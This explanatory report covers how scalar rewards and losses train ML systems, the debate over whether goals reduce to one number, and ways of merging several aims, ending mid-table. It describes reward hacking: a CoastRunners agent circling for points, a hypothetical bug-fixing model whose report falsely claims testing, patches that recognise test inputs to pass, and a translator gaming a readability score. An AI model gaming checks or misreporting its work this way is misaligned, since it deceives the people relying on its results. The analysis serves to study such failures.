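# Goals as a Single Number: Scalar Rewards, Irrelevant Rewards and the Loopholes They Leave

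## What a reward or loss function does in training

In machine learning, a loss function or reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a system's behaviour. Training changes the system in many small steps so that the loss goes down or the reward goes up. A separate training program computes the number and uses it to determine what to change, so the system need not represent the number internally.

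The intended goal is what the system's designers want, such as a correct answer or a working program, whether or not anyone has written it down. The training program has no access to this goal and works only with the number. The number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designers use in place of what they want. Exam marks are a proxy for learning in the same sense, and they fail in some of the same ways.

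### Moving one number

A neural network is a very large formula. What it does depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that can run into the billions. To train it, the program measures the loss and then works out the gradient, a list that records for each parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. It then moves every parameter a small step against its entry in the list. All the standard training methods repeat this operation, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter that illustrates it with a loss of only two parameters:

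$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$$

At the starting point (−5, −2), the loss is 10.5 and the gradient is (−1, −8), so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising the second lowers it eight times as fast. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient gives (−4.9, −1.2), where the loss is about 5.3. Repeating this step brings the loss close to zero. The steps have to stay small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current point. Here, steps of more than half the gradient make the second parameter overshoot further each time.

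One reason the method needs a single number, called a scalar, is that any two numbers can be compared, so candidate models can be ranked. Suppose each model instead had two losses, one for wrong answers and one for slow answers, and model A scored (2, 7) while model B scored (3, 4). Neither model is better on both losses, so the scores alone don't settle which to keep. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) explains that such lists have only a partial order, which means some pairs have no winner.

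The other reason training needs a single number is that two losses have two gradients, which may point in opposite directions, and the parameters can make only one move at a time. PyTorch, a popular software library for training neural networks, has this requirement built in. If a programmer requests the gradient of a list of numbers without supplying weights for the entries, PyTorch stops with the error "grad can be implicitly created only for scalar outputs".

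There is a partial way around this. The common practice is to combine several losses into one scalar and then take its gradient, but Quinton and Rey keep the losses apart for longer. Their method computes a gradient for each loss, adjusts each gradient so that it no longer works against any of the others, and averages the results. With a small enough step, no loss gets worse. Even so, everything ends up in one direction of change. The merging happens later and more carefully, but it still happens. (Whether every goal can be written as one number to begin with is a separate and disputed question.)

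### Predicting the next token

Language models start out by learning to predict text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that the human author actually wrote. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

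$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The program averages this loss over a huge collection of text. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this stage, called pre-training, as maximising the likelihood of a fixed dataset, which is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy.

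With this loss, every position in the text has a known right answer, and the loss changes smoothly as the parameters change, so its gradient can always be computed. The loss does not measure truth or helpfulness, so a low loss does not ensure useful text.

### Scoring what the model produces

Many tasks have no single right text to copy. A software bug may have hundreds of acceptable repairs, and the designer may not have written any of them. Reinforcement learning handles such tasks by letting the system try things and rewarding what works. The system being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. A language model is a policy because it chooses each token based on the text before it.

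This report uses "checker" for whatever awards the reward, though many papers say "verifier". The checker can be a program, another model or a person. Murphy points out that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned only from checks of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists these checks as answer matching, running code, and a rule about format.

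A verdict of pass or fail has no useful gradient of its own. The training program instead changes how likely the model is to produce each output, making outputs that scored well more likely and outputs that scored badly less so. For that it needs a standard of comparison. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, takes the standard from the model's other attempts. In the procedure that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the program samples a group of outputs for the same question, has each one scored, computes an advantage for each, and updates the model. The advantage is how much better an output scored than the others in its group, and it sets how strongly training reinforces that output. For an output with reward $r_i$, in a group whose rewards have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

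$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Take four outputs scored 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the scores lie 0.5 above it or 0.5 below. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1, +1. Training pushes up the probability of the first and last outputs and pushes down the other two with equal force. (The exact size depends on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared distances gives ±0.87.)

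The advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group. Scores of 10, 0, 0, 10 would give the same advantages. A success gets a larger advantage when it is the only one in the group, so scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the successful output +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however good or bad the outputs were. Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation. Murphy reports that it can make training unstable on very easy or very hard questions, where the scores barely vary and the divisor is tiny, and that a variant called Dr GRPO leaves it out. Scores of 1, 0, 0, 1 would then give advantages of ±0.5.

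GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so if an answer with nine good sentences and one false one passes the check, training makes all ten sentences more likely.

### A model that repairs bugs

One example is a model that repairs software bugs. It receives a codebase and a bug report, looks through the files, edits them, runs commands, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) with a short report of what it did. Its designer wants four things: the patch should fix the bug, nothing else should break, the code should be readable, and the report should be honest.

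The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This choice is realistic, since *SWE-World* (2026) defines its reward this way and *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule the standard recipe for training software engineering agents. *CodeLift* distinguishes two kinds of test, which match the designer's first two aims. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass and should keep passing, so they catch new damage. No test covers readability or honesty.

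Suppose the model submits four patches for one bug and they score 1, 0, 0, 1. The first is a clean repair with an accurate report. The second fixes the bug but breaks the program's date display. The third changes nothing. The fourth fixes the bug with messy, copied code, and its report describes careful testing that never took place. By the calculation above, the fourth patch gets an advantage of +1, the same as the first, so training reinforces its false claim of testing as strongly as its fix.

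This defect does not make the reward a poor one. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls running the code the most faithful reward for this job, because the patch ultimately has to work. The reward also trains models effectively. When Xu and colleagues used the pass-all-tests reward to train an open model with about 30 billion parameters, its success rate per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks, rose from 26.0 to 34.6 percent. But the benchmark counts a repair as successful when tests pass, so the gain is evidence only about the first two aims.

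### The CoastRunners boat race

The best-known case of a reward going wrong is much older and involves a video game, not a language model. In December 2016 OpenAI was testing reinforcement learning on video games, including a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they trained an agent to increase the score.

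The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer its boat in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat catching fire, crashing into others and going the wrong way. The agent never finished the course, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

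Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the problem to badly designed reward shaping, which means rewarding steps along the way to make a task easier to learn. These extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest. Murphy describes a form of shaping that provably avoids this by rewarding the change in some measure of progress. The boat got points from the same targets on every lap. Had it instead been rewarded for its change in position along the course, a lap of the lagoon would have earned roughly nothing, because it ends where it began.

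Researchers call this kind of exploitation by a trained system reward hacking, or specification gaming. It also occurs in systems other than simple game-playing agents. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and argue that modern models' abilities can make such failures worse.

### Three different faults

The bug-repair reward and the boat race went wrong in different ways, and rewards can also go wrong in a third way. People often call all three a "bad reward", which makes it hard to know what to fix.

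Merging the bug-repair designer's four aims into one number loses information, because patches that differ in ways that matter can get the same score. The patch that broke the date display and the patch that did nothing both scored 0. Even a perfect judge who awarded 1 only when a patch met all four aims would not solve this problem. The reward would be relevant, and there would be nothing to exploit because no bad patch could earn it. But a 0 could still mean either one confusing variable name or a deleted codebase, and training would push equally hard against both patches within a group.

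An irrelevant reward carries no information about whether the output met the intended goal. Suppose the machine that runs the tests breaks and reports passes and failures at random, with equal probability. Four patches could score 1, 0, 0, 1, and the GRPO formula would return +1, −1, −1, +1 as before, because it treats random scores the same way as real ones. Over many groups these pushes tend to cancel out, because every patch has the same chance of a pass. This fault does not depend on how many aims the designer has, and would remain even if the only aim were to fix the bug. The model also can't exploit this reward, because no way of writing a patch makes a pass more likely.

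A loophole is a behaviour that the policy can reach and repeat, and that earns reward without meeting the intended goal. Hitting the targets in the lagoon was one, because the boat could steer there and the targets kept coming back. This loophole didn't come from merging several aims into one number, since the boat would have earned the same reward there even if the designers had only wanted it to finish the race. The score was also relevant in ordinary play, because a boat that follows the route hits the targets along it. In bug repair, a patch could check for the tests' inputs and return the expected answers, leaving the bug in place for everyone else. If the same trick works on the next bug, each success makes the model more likely to use it again.

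One reward can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one does not fix the others. More varied tests would make it harder to pass by recognising the inputs, but they would not prevent the invented report, because no test checks the report.

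## Deciding whether a goal can be written as one number

The bug-repair designer has four aims, but the training program accepts only one number. Scoring by tests alone leaves out two of the aims, readability and honesty, though the designer could add checks for them. Even then, there may be no single number that ranks every possible outcome exactly as the designer would. In that case, better checks can't capture the whole goal, and the designer has to give up part of it or train in some other way.

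### Two claims about reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that such a number always exists. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. (The expected total is the average over everything that chance might bring.)

The best argument for the hypothesis is that one number can express many kinds of goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, point out that it can represent a weighted mix of objectives, a balance between short-term and long-term results, or a dislike of risk. A person can also supply the number, which allows for goals that people can recognise but not define. For example, a designer who can't define readable code can still score a patch for readability.

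"Reward Is Enough", which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that intelligence and all its abilities may arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. The paper argues that a single reward explains why the squirrel has these abilities and how they work together, which would be unclear if each had its own objective. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a system that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to join the pieces. AlphaZero learned all of these from wins and losses, and also found new openings.

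Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while "Reward is enough" is about what a system learns by pursuing a reward. AlphaZero is evidence only for the second claim, because the rules of Go already define winning. The bug-repair designer has no rules that define a successful repair, so Sutton's hypothesis is the claim to examine here.

### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which Sutton's claim holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the system observed and did. For the bug-repair model, a history includes every file opened, every edit, every command with its output, and the final report. One policy can produce different histories on different runs, so the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a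 90 percent chance of a clean repair and a 10 percent chance of no change. The preferences may belong to the designer, and may concern things the system never observes.

The first condition is completeness, which means that given any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or finds them equally good. A designer who can't compare the two doesn't meet this condition.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If a clean repair is at least as good as a messy one, and a messy one is at least as good as none, then a clean repair is at least as good as none. Someone with circular preferences could pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with.

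Independence means that if two options have the same chance of being replaced by the same third outcome, the better option stays better. Suppose the designer prefers patch A to patch B, and a coin toss decides whether the chosen patch goes in. On tails, the old code stays. The designer should still choose A, since tails brings the same result either way.

Continuity requires that, when three outcomes are ranked, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, a designer might rank a clean repair above no change, and no change above a deleted codebase. Suppose the designer is indifferent between no change and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of a clean repair and a 1 percent chance of deletion. This break-even point turns the ranking into numbers. If deletion scores 0 and a clean repair scores 1, no change scores 0.99.

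These four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences meet all four exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, which concerns time. It attaches a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 to each possible step. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ must multiply the difference in their utility $u$ by that number:

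$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Suppose $A$ is worth 10, $B$ is worth 4, and the step is a minute's wait. If γ is 1, the difference stays at 6, so the wait changes the value of both histories by the same amount. If γ is 0.5, the difference shrinks to 3, because later events count half as much. A step can shrink the difference, even to zero, but it can't reverse the order.

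The theorem is that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if a reward $r$ that depends on the latest step alone, together with the discount γ, represents it:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If opening a file earns −1 with a discount of 0.9, and submitting a good patch then earns 10, the two-step history is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Most of the proof in this direction is a single substitution. If the empty history has utility 0 and $r(t)$ is the utility of the step $t$ alone, replacing $B$ with the empty history in the fifth condition gives the theorem's formula.

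A single-number reward of this kind can express a designer's preferences exactly if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions, however many aims went into them. Bowling and colleagues argue that the conditions apply to the goal and not to how well anyone pursues it, so the objection that people are often irrational does not apply. A designer can also accept the conditions as demands of rationality and revise any preference that breaks them, though how reasonable that is depends on the condition.

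### Values that resist comparison

Suppose the designer calls two patches equally good, although one is easier to read and the other handles unusual inputs better. We can test this by slightly improving the readable patch, say with a helpful comment, and asking the designer to compare the two again. If the original patches were equal, the improved one should now win. If the designer still can't choose, no scores can match these judgments. Equal scores for the originals would make the improved patch better than its rival, and unequal scores would make one original better than the other, contradicting the designer's first answer.

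The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument, and *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies her version to the reward hypothesis. Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. Adding whipped cream improves the pie but may not settle the choice. She concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable but neither better, worse nor equal. One objection is that the diner doesn't know which tastes better. Chang picked taste to block this objection, since someone who has tried both desserts is the final authority on which they enjoy more. That doesn't fully rule it out, because people can be unsure even of their own tastes. Either way, the designer has no complete ranking to write down.

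Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve such choices, but the consequence for training is milder. On Chang's account, people resolve hard choices by committing to an option, which gives them a reason they lacked before. Goodman's example is hiring software, where several definitions of fairness conflict mathematically and none is plainly correct. People have to commit to one, and engineers can then build it in. The bug-repair designer can likewise decide in favor of readability. The reward then reflects that decision, and another reasonable designer could have chosen differently.

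In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want researchers to notice when they make such decisions. They argue that writing down a reward forces the goal to meet all five conditions, whether or not the designer has thought about them. Their main example is completeness. A reward has to score a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, even though the two may not be comparable.

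### Moral judgements that form a circle

Many circular preferences are slips, and a designer who notices one can correct it. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that others come from moral convictions that people are unwilling to give up. The examples are from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes as follows:

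1. Start with a population in which everyone has an excellent life. Make them all a little happier, and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse, since nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living.
2. Now give everyone the same wellbeing, slightly above that of the newcomers. If there are enough newcomers, this seems at least as good, because it ends the inequality and helps the vast majority.
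3. Raise everyone by the same small amount, so that their lives are still barely worth living. This is clearly better.
4. The huge final population is therefore better than the excellent one. Yet most people also believe that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If the first population was of that kind, the judgements form a circle.

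The four judgements form a circle, so no single score can satisfy them all. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives, such as how to share out scarce medical care, should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from people's choices doesn't help if the result is again a complete ranking. Eckersley instead proposes an objective that leaves some comparisons open, or one that gives only a probability that one outcome is better. Even with probabilities, every complete ranking violates at least one judgement in a circle of $n$, so the chances of violating the individual judgements can't all be below $1/n$. With four judgements, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

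Some philosophers reply that one of the judgements must be false, however convincing it seems, and a reward need not respect a false judgement. Eckersley answers that people don't agree on which one to drop, so building a choice into a powerful system now would be irresponsible. This disagreement is a good reason for caution about who decides, but it doesn't show that a complete ranking is impossible once someone has decided. Leaving comparisons open also has a drawback, because the system still has to act. It could ask a person, do nothing or choose at random, and Eckersley considers none of the available options ideal. This problem rarely arises in bug repair, but it might in a system that allocates organs or hospital beds.

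### Strict priorities

A literal "safety first" rule violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose that outcome is the deletion of customers' data. A clean repair is better than no change, which is better than deletion, so continuity requires some gamble between repair and deletion that is exactly as good as no change. But if the chance of a clean repair is below 100 percent, some chance of deletion remains and the gamble is worse than no change. At 100 percent it is better, so there is no chance of repair at which the two are equally good.

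A single number can fail to represent a strict priority even when no gambles are involved. Suppose safety can take any value from 0 to 1, and speed matters only when two outcomes are equally safe. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Now suppose some function $f$ gave every outcome a score that matched this order.

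1. At each safety level $s$, take one slow outcome and one fast outcome. The fast one is better, so $f(s, \text{fast})$ is greater than $f(s, \text{slow})$, and there is a gap between the two scores on the number line.
2. Take a higher safety level $s'$. Even the slow outcome there beats the fast one at $s$, so the whole gap for $s'$ lies above the whole gap for $s$. No two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. Pick one from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, each safety level gets a different fraction.
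4. It is possible to put all the fractions in a list, with a first, a second and so on. The safety levels could then go in a list too, in the order of their fractions. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. So $f$ cannot exist.

A list of numbers, compared from first to last, replaces the single number. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that such a list can always represent preferences that meet the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. They extend the theorem to sequences of steps, so a system could compare policies first by the probability of staying safe and then by the expected reward.

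The standard reply is that real measurements are finite, and a finite set of outcomes can always be scored. If safety has whole grades from 0 to 10 and speed has whole grades from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + speed reproduces the strict priority of safety over speed exactly. This works when outcomes are certain, but training maximises an expected value, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing one safety grade lowers the expected score by only 0.1 points. A policy that took this risk to gain 50 points of speed would score higher. If the weight on safety were a million instead of 100, that policy would score lower, but one that took a risk below 1 in 20,000 for the same gain would still score higher. A large enough weight can rule out every such trade if the set of policies is fixed and finite, but not if the risks can vary continuously.

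The designer should therefore ask whether even a tiny reduction in risk is worth any loss of speed. Few people who say "safety first" would agree that it is. Under a strict priority for safety, speed would matter only when choosing between policies with exactly the same risk, and such ties would almost never occur if risks vary continuously. Most designers probably want to give safety a very large weight, which one number can represent.

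### Limits that apply on average

Some requirements have to be met, but exceeding them adds no value. Such a requirement is easy to write as a number when it applies to each outcome separately. For example, a repair can score 1 if it finishes within the time limit, however early, and 0 if it doesn't. This is harder when the limit applies to the average repair time.

Suppose the designer wants to fix as many bugs as possible while spending at most $5 per bug on average. The options are a thrifty method, a thorough method, and skipping the bug at no cost.

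| Plan | Bugs fixed | Average cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 40% | $4 | Yes |
| Thorough | 80% | $8 | No |
| Coin toss: thrifty or skip | 20% | $2 | Yes |
| Coin toss: thorough or skip | 40% | $4 | Yes |

The thrifty method ranks above the thorough one, which exceeds the budget. But when a coin toss mixes each method with the same alternative, the thorough method ranks higher. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, so no expected reward represents the goal. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

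The best plan here is to use the thorough method on a random five bugs in eight and skip the rest, which fixes 50 percent of bugs at an average cost of exactly $5 per bug. But the expected reward of a random mix is the weighted average of the rewards of its parts, so a mix can never score higher than the best of them. Adding a penalty for spending doesn't solve this problem. If the penalty for each dollar cancels the reward for fixing 10 percent of the bugs, all three methods score zero and the reward gives no reason to choose one plan over another.

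Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things have many goals like this. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death below some limit, and it dies if its temperature or acidity goes outside certain limits. Such goals are a serious objection to the reward hypothesis when the limit applies to an average or a probability. A limit on temperature at each moment is easier to express, because a reward can penalise leaving the safe range.

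Attitudes to risk can violate independence too. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options, so under independence the choice should not change. Economists call this the Allais paradox, and Abel and colleagues cite it as evidence that the condition excludes some sensitivity to risk. Silver and colleagues are still right that a reward can express some risk aversion, since it can value a second million less than the first, but it can't express a preference for certainty itself.

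One can also keep independence but apply it more narrowly. Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence to chance in the environment but not to the policy's own random choices. The bonus follows from the conditions under this restriction, but violates them if independence also covers the policy's random choices.

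### Goals that depend on earlier steps

Honesty in the bug-repair model's report is a goal that depends on what the model did earlier. The sentence "I ran the full test suite" is honest only if the model ran the tests, but a reward that depends only on the latest step gives the sentence the same score either way. The fifth condition fails because running the tests changes which of two reports is better. Before the model runs them, it is better to report that it hasn't, and afterwards it is better to report that it has.

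The usual remedy is to add information to the state, which is everything available to the reward function at each step. If the state records whether the tests have run, the latest step contains everything needed to judge the report. Bowling and colleagues note that the same remedy handles a well-known counterexample, in which an agent must take different actions in two places but may choose which action to take in each.

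This condition is about memory. If the first four conditions hold, every whole history has a utility, and a designer can reward each step by how much it raises that utility. However, computing the rise may require the entire past. A checker that reads the whole transcript before scoring it already has that past. For longer tasks, a compact record is more practical, and *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences over full histories in order to reduce them to a smaller state. Keeping a record of the past doesn't help when the designer can't make a comparison or when a break-even point doesn't exist.

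Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis most bluntly, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Their later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), finds that a single reward based on the latest step cannot express most goals in three classes: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" ones. Modal goals concern what could happen as well as what does, such as ensuring that users can always undo a patch. Bowling and colleagues also accept that some goals have no such reward. Skalse and Abate count these goals as refuting the hypothesis, whereas Bowling and colleagues state the conditions that exclude them and leave open whether every sensible goal must meet those conditions.

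### The case for keeping several numbers

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the main reply to Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward could produce some abilities, including learning and imitation, but argue that intelligence in general must balance conflicting objectives. A single number can't express a strict priority, and weighted sums miss some trade-offs. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of reward maximisation. Vamplew and colleagues reply that methods built for lists of numbers are more general, because a single number is a list of length one.

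Critics of the hypothesis also draw evidence from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the brain values food more as hunger grows. This shows that animals use several signals, but not that one number couldn't represent the result, because a reward that gives more for food when the animal is hungry is still one number. Hamidi and Deacon, themselves critics of the hypothesis, concede that a fixed rule can merge many drives and that the state can include changes in context.

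Hamidi and Deacon's argument against completeness is weaker than their argument about limits. They note that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and that nothing ranks one above the other. But here an outside observer is comparing two species. No grasshopper has to choose between its own life and that of grass, so the example doesn't show that any single agent has incomplete preferences.

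The practical objections to a single number are stronger. A single number fixes the balance between aims before training starts, and a system that has seen only the total has little information to help it adapt if the designer's priorities change. A system that has learned about each aim separately can switch to a new balance quickly. It can also report which aim suffered when something goes wrong. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns good policies for many possible balances and selects one, possibly with feedback from users. A human or AI overseer then reviews the results and can change the balance. The system still has to combine the aims when it acts, but the overseer can see which trade-off it made.

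Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument is less decisive. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, quarry stone, persuade people to help and even found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. That machine is dangerous because it pursues a badly chosen goal without limit, but a machine with several badly chosen goals could be dangerous too. Separate rewards help only if someone includes the aims that matter, such as avoiding harm.

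By 2026, some of the debate had moved from whether the hypothesis is true to which way of writing goals suits a given task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as one of several languages for goals, alongside ordered priorities, constraints, logical formulas about time, and rules for keeping a running total within a range. Many of the others can express goals that a reward based only on the latest step can't. Reward has a computational advantage because it works with dynamic programming, a family of methods that find good decisions by working backwards from their later consequences. In Abel and Ho's comparison, ordered priorities express more than reward does but lack dynamic programming support.

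## Combining several aims into one number

Suppose the bug-repair designer accepts some loss of precision and uses one number. Each patch has several scores, such as one from the tests, one for readability and one for the honesty of the report. The designer has to merge them, and the method affects what the model learns.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

The usual method is a weighted sum. The designer multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results:

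$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

A weighted sum of the scores is simple and works with every standard training method, but no choice of weights can select certain compromises. Suppose three behaviours score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims, and the weights are $w$ and $1-w$. The totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so one of the first two totals is at least 5, and the balanced behaviour always loses. A better compromise of (6, 6) would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of the two scores, (6, 6) lies above the straight line between the extremes and (4, 4) lies below it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, in which weighted sums miss some options that no other option beats on all aims.

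How much this matters depends on whether the designer cares about averages or about each run. A policy that alternates between the first two behaviours averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both aims. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in a standard setting the achievable averages form a shape with no dents, so some set of weights makes each of the best averages optimal. (It may tie with others. With equal weights, the alternating policy and both extremes total 5.)

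If the aims in bug repair are working code and readable code, each patch has to meet both, so the average across patches is the wrong measure. A policy that alternates between the aims never produces a good patch, only unreadable fixes and readable patches that fix nothing.

A different formula can select the balanced behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes Chebyshev scalarisation, which sets an ideal point and penalises the largest weighted shortfall from it. With an ideal of (10, 10) and weights of 1, the largest shortfalls for the three behaviours are 10, 10 and 6, so the formula selects (4, 4). The result is still one number, so the problem here came from the weighted sum, not from using a single number.

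The designer has to apply this formula to each run, though, rather than to the average outcome. The alternating policy's average outcome, (5, 5), has a shortfall of only 5, while each of its runs has a shortfall of 10. *gTLO* (2022) points out that the two calculations generally give different results for any formula other than a weighted sum. The values of such formulas also don't add up step by step, which makes them harder to combine with methods that total the reward as a task proceeds.

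### Different scores with the same advantage

Training can lose more information after the designer has merged the scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this can erase differences between totals.

With two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, each output totals 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071 (dividing by one less than the number of outputs), so the advantages are (−0.7071, 0.7071). If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap between the outputs and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same, as they do for totals of 1 and 2. When the other output meets neither aim, an output that meets both therefore gets no stronger push than one that meets only one.

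Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. When two outputs have totals of 0 and 2, the second is ahead on both rewards, so each reward contributes (−0.7071, 0.7071) and the sum is (−1.4142, 1.4142). When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward differs, so the advantages are (−0.7071, 0.7071). GDPO then rescales the advantages across the batch of questions so that they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

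Some differences between outputs still disappear under GDPO. If one output meets only the first aim and the other meets only the second, the two contributions cancel and both advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues present a case with three outputs where they say GDPO preserves the difference, with a first reward of (1, 1, 0) and a second of (0, 0, 1). With equal weights, however, these also cancel, because each reward is 1 where the other is 0.

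In *BalCapRL*, a paper from Apple on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse with rewards that vary continuously. Any two captions with equal totals get equal advantages when compared against the same other captions. This follows from adding the rewards together, and a designer who chose the weights carefully may want it. Normalising each reward separately in effect changes those weights, because it divides each reward by how much it varied within the group. A yes-or-no reward that one output in sixteen earns then counts for about twice as much as one that half of them earn.

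The best case for separate normalisation is that designers rarely know how much each reward will vary. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more between outputs, so it dominated the sum. One model, from Meta's Llama family, eventually produced simplified English instead of Japanese. Simplified English contains no difficult Japanese words, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge that had no role in training preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time. When the researchers normalised the rewards separately, the figure was 68.8 percent.

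### How well separate normalisation works

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on three tasks. In tool calling, a model had to request the right software functions in a fixed format. It trained on about 4,000 examples, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The results for this task are averages over five training runs. In mathematics, models made 16 attempts at each of 40,000 competition problems and earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In coding, a model trained on 24,000 problems and was rewarded for the share of tests it passed, for running without errors, and for staying within the length limit while passing every test.

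| Task and model size | Measure (%) | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics contest, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
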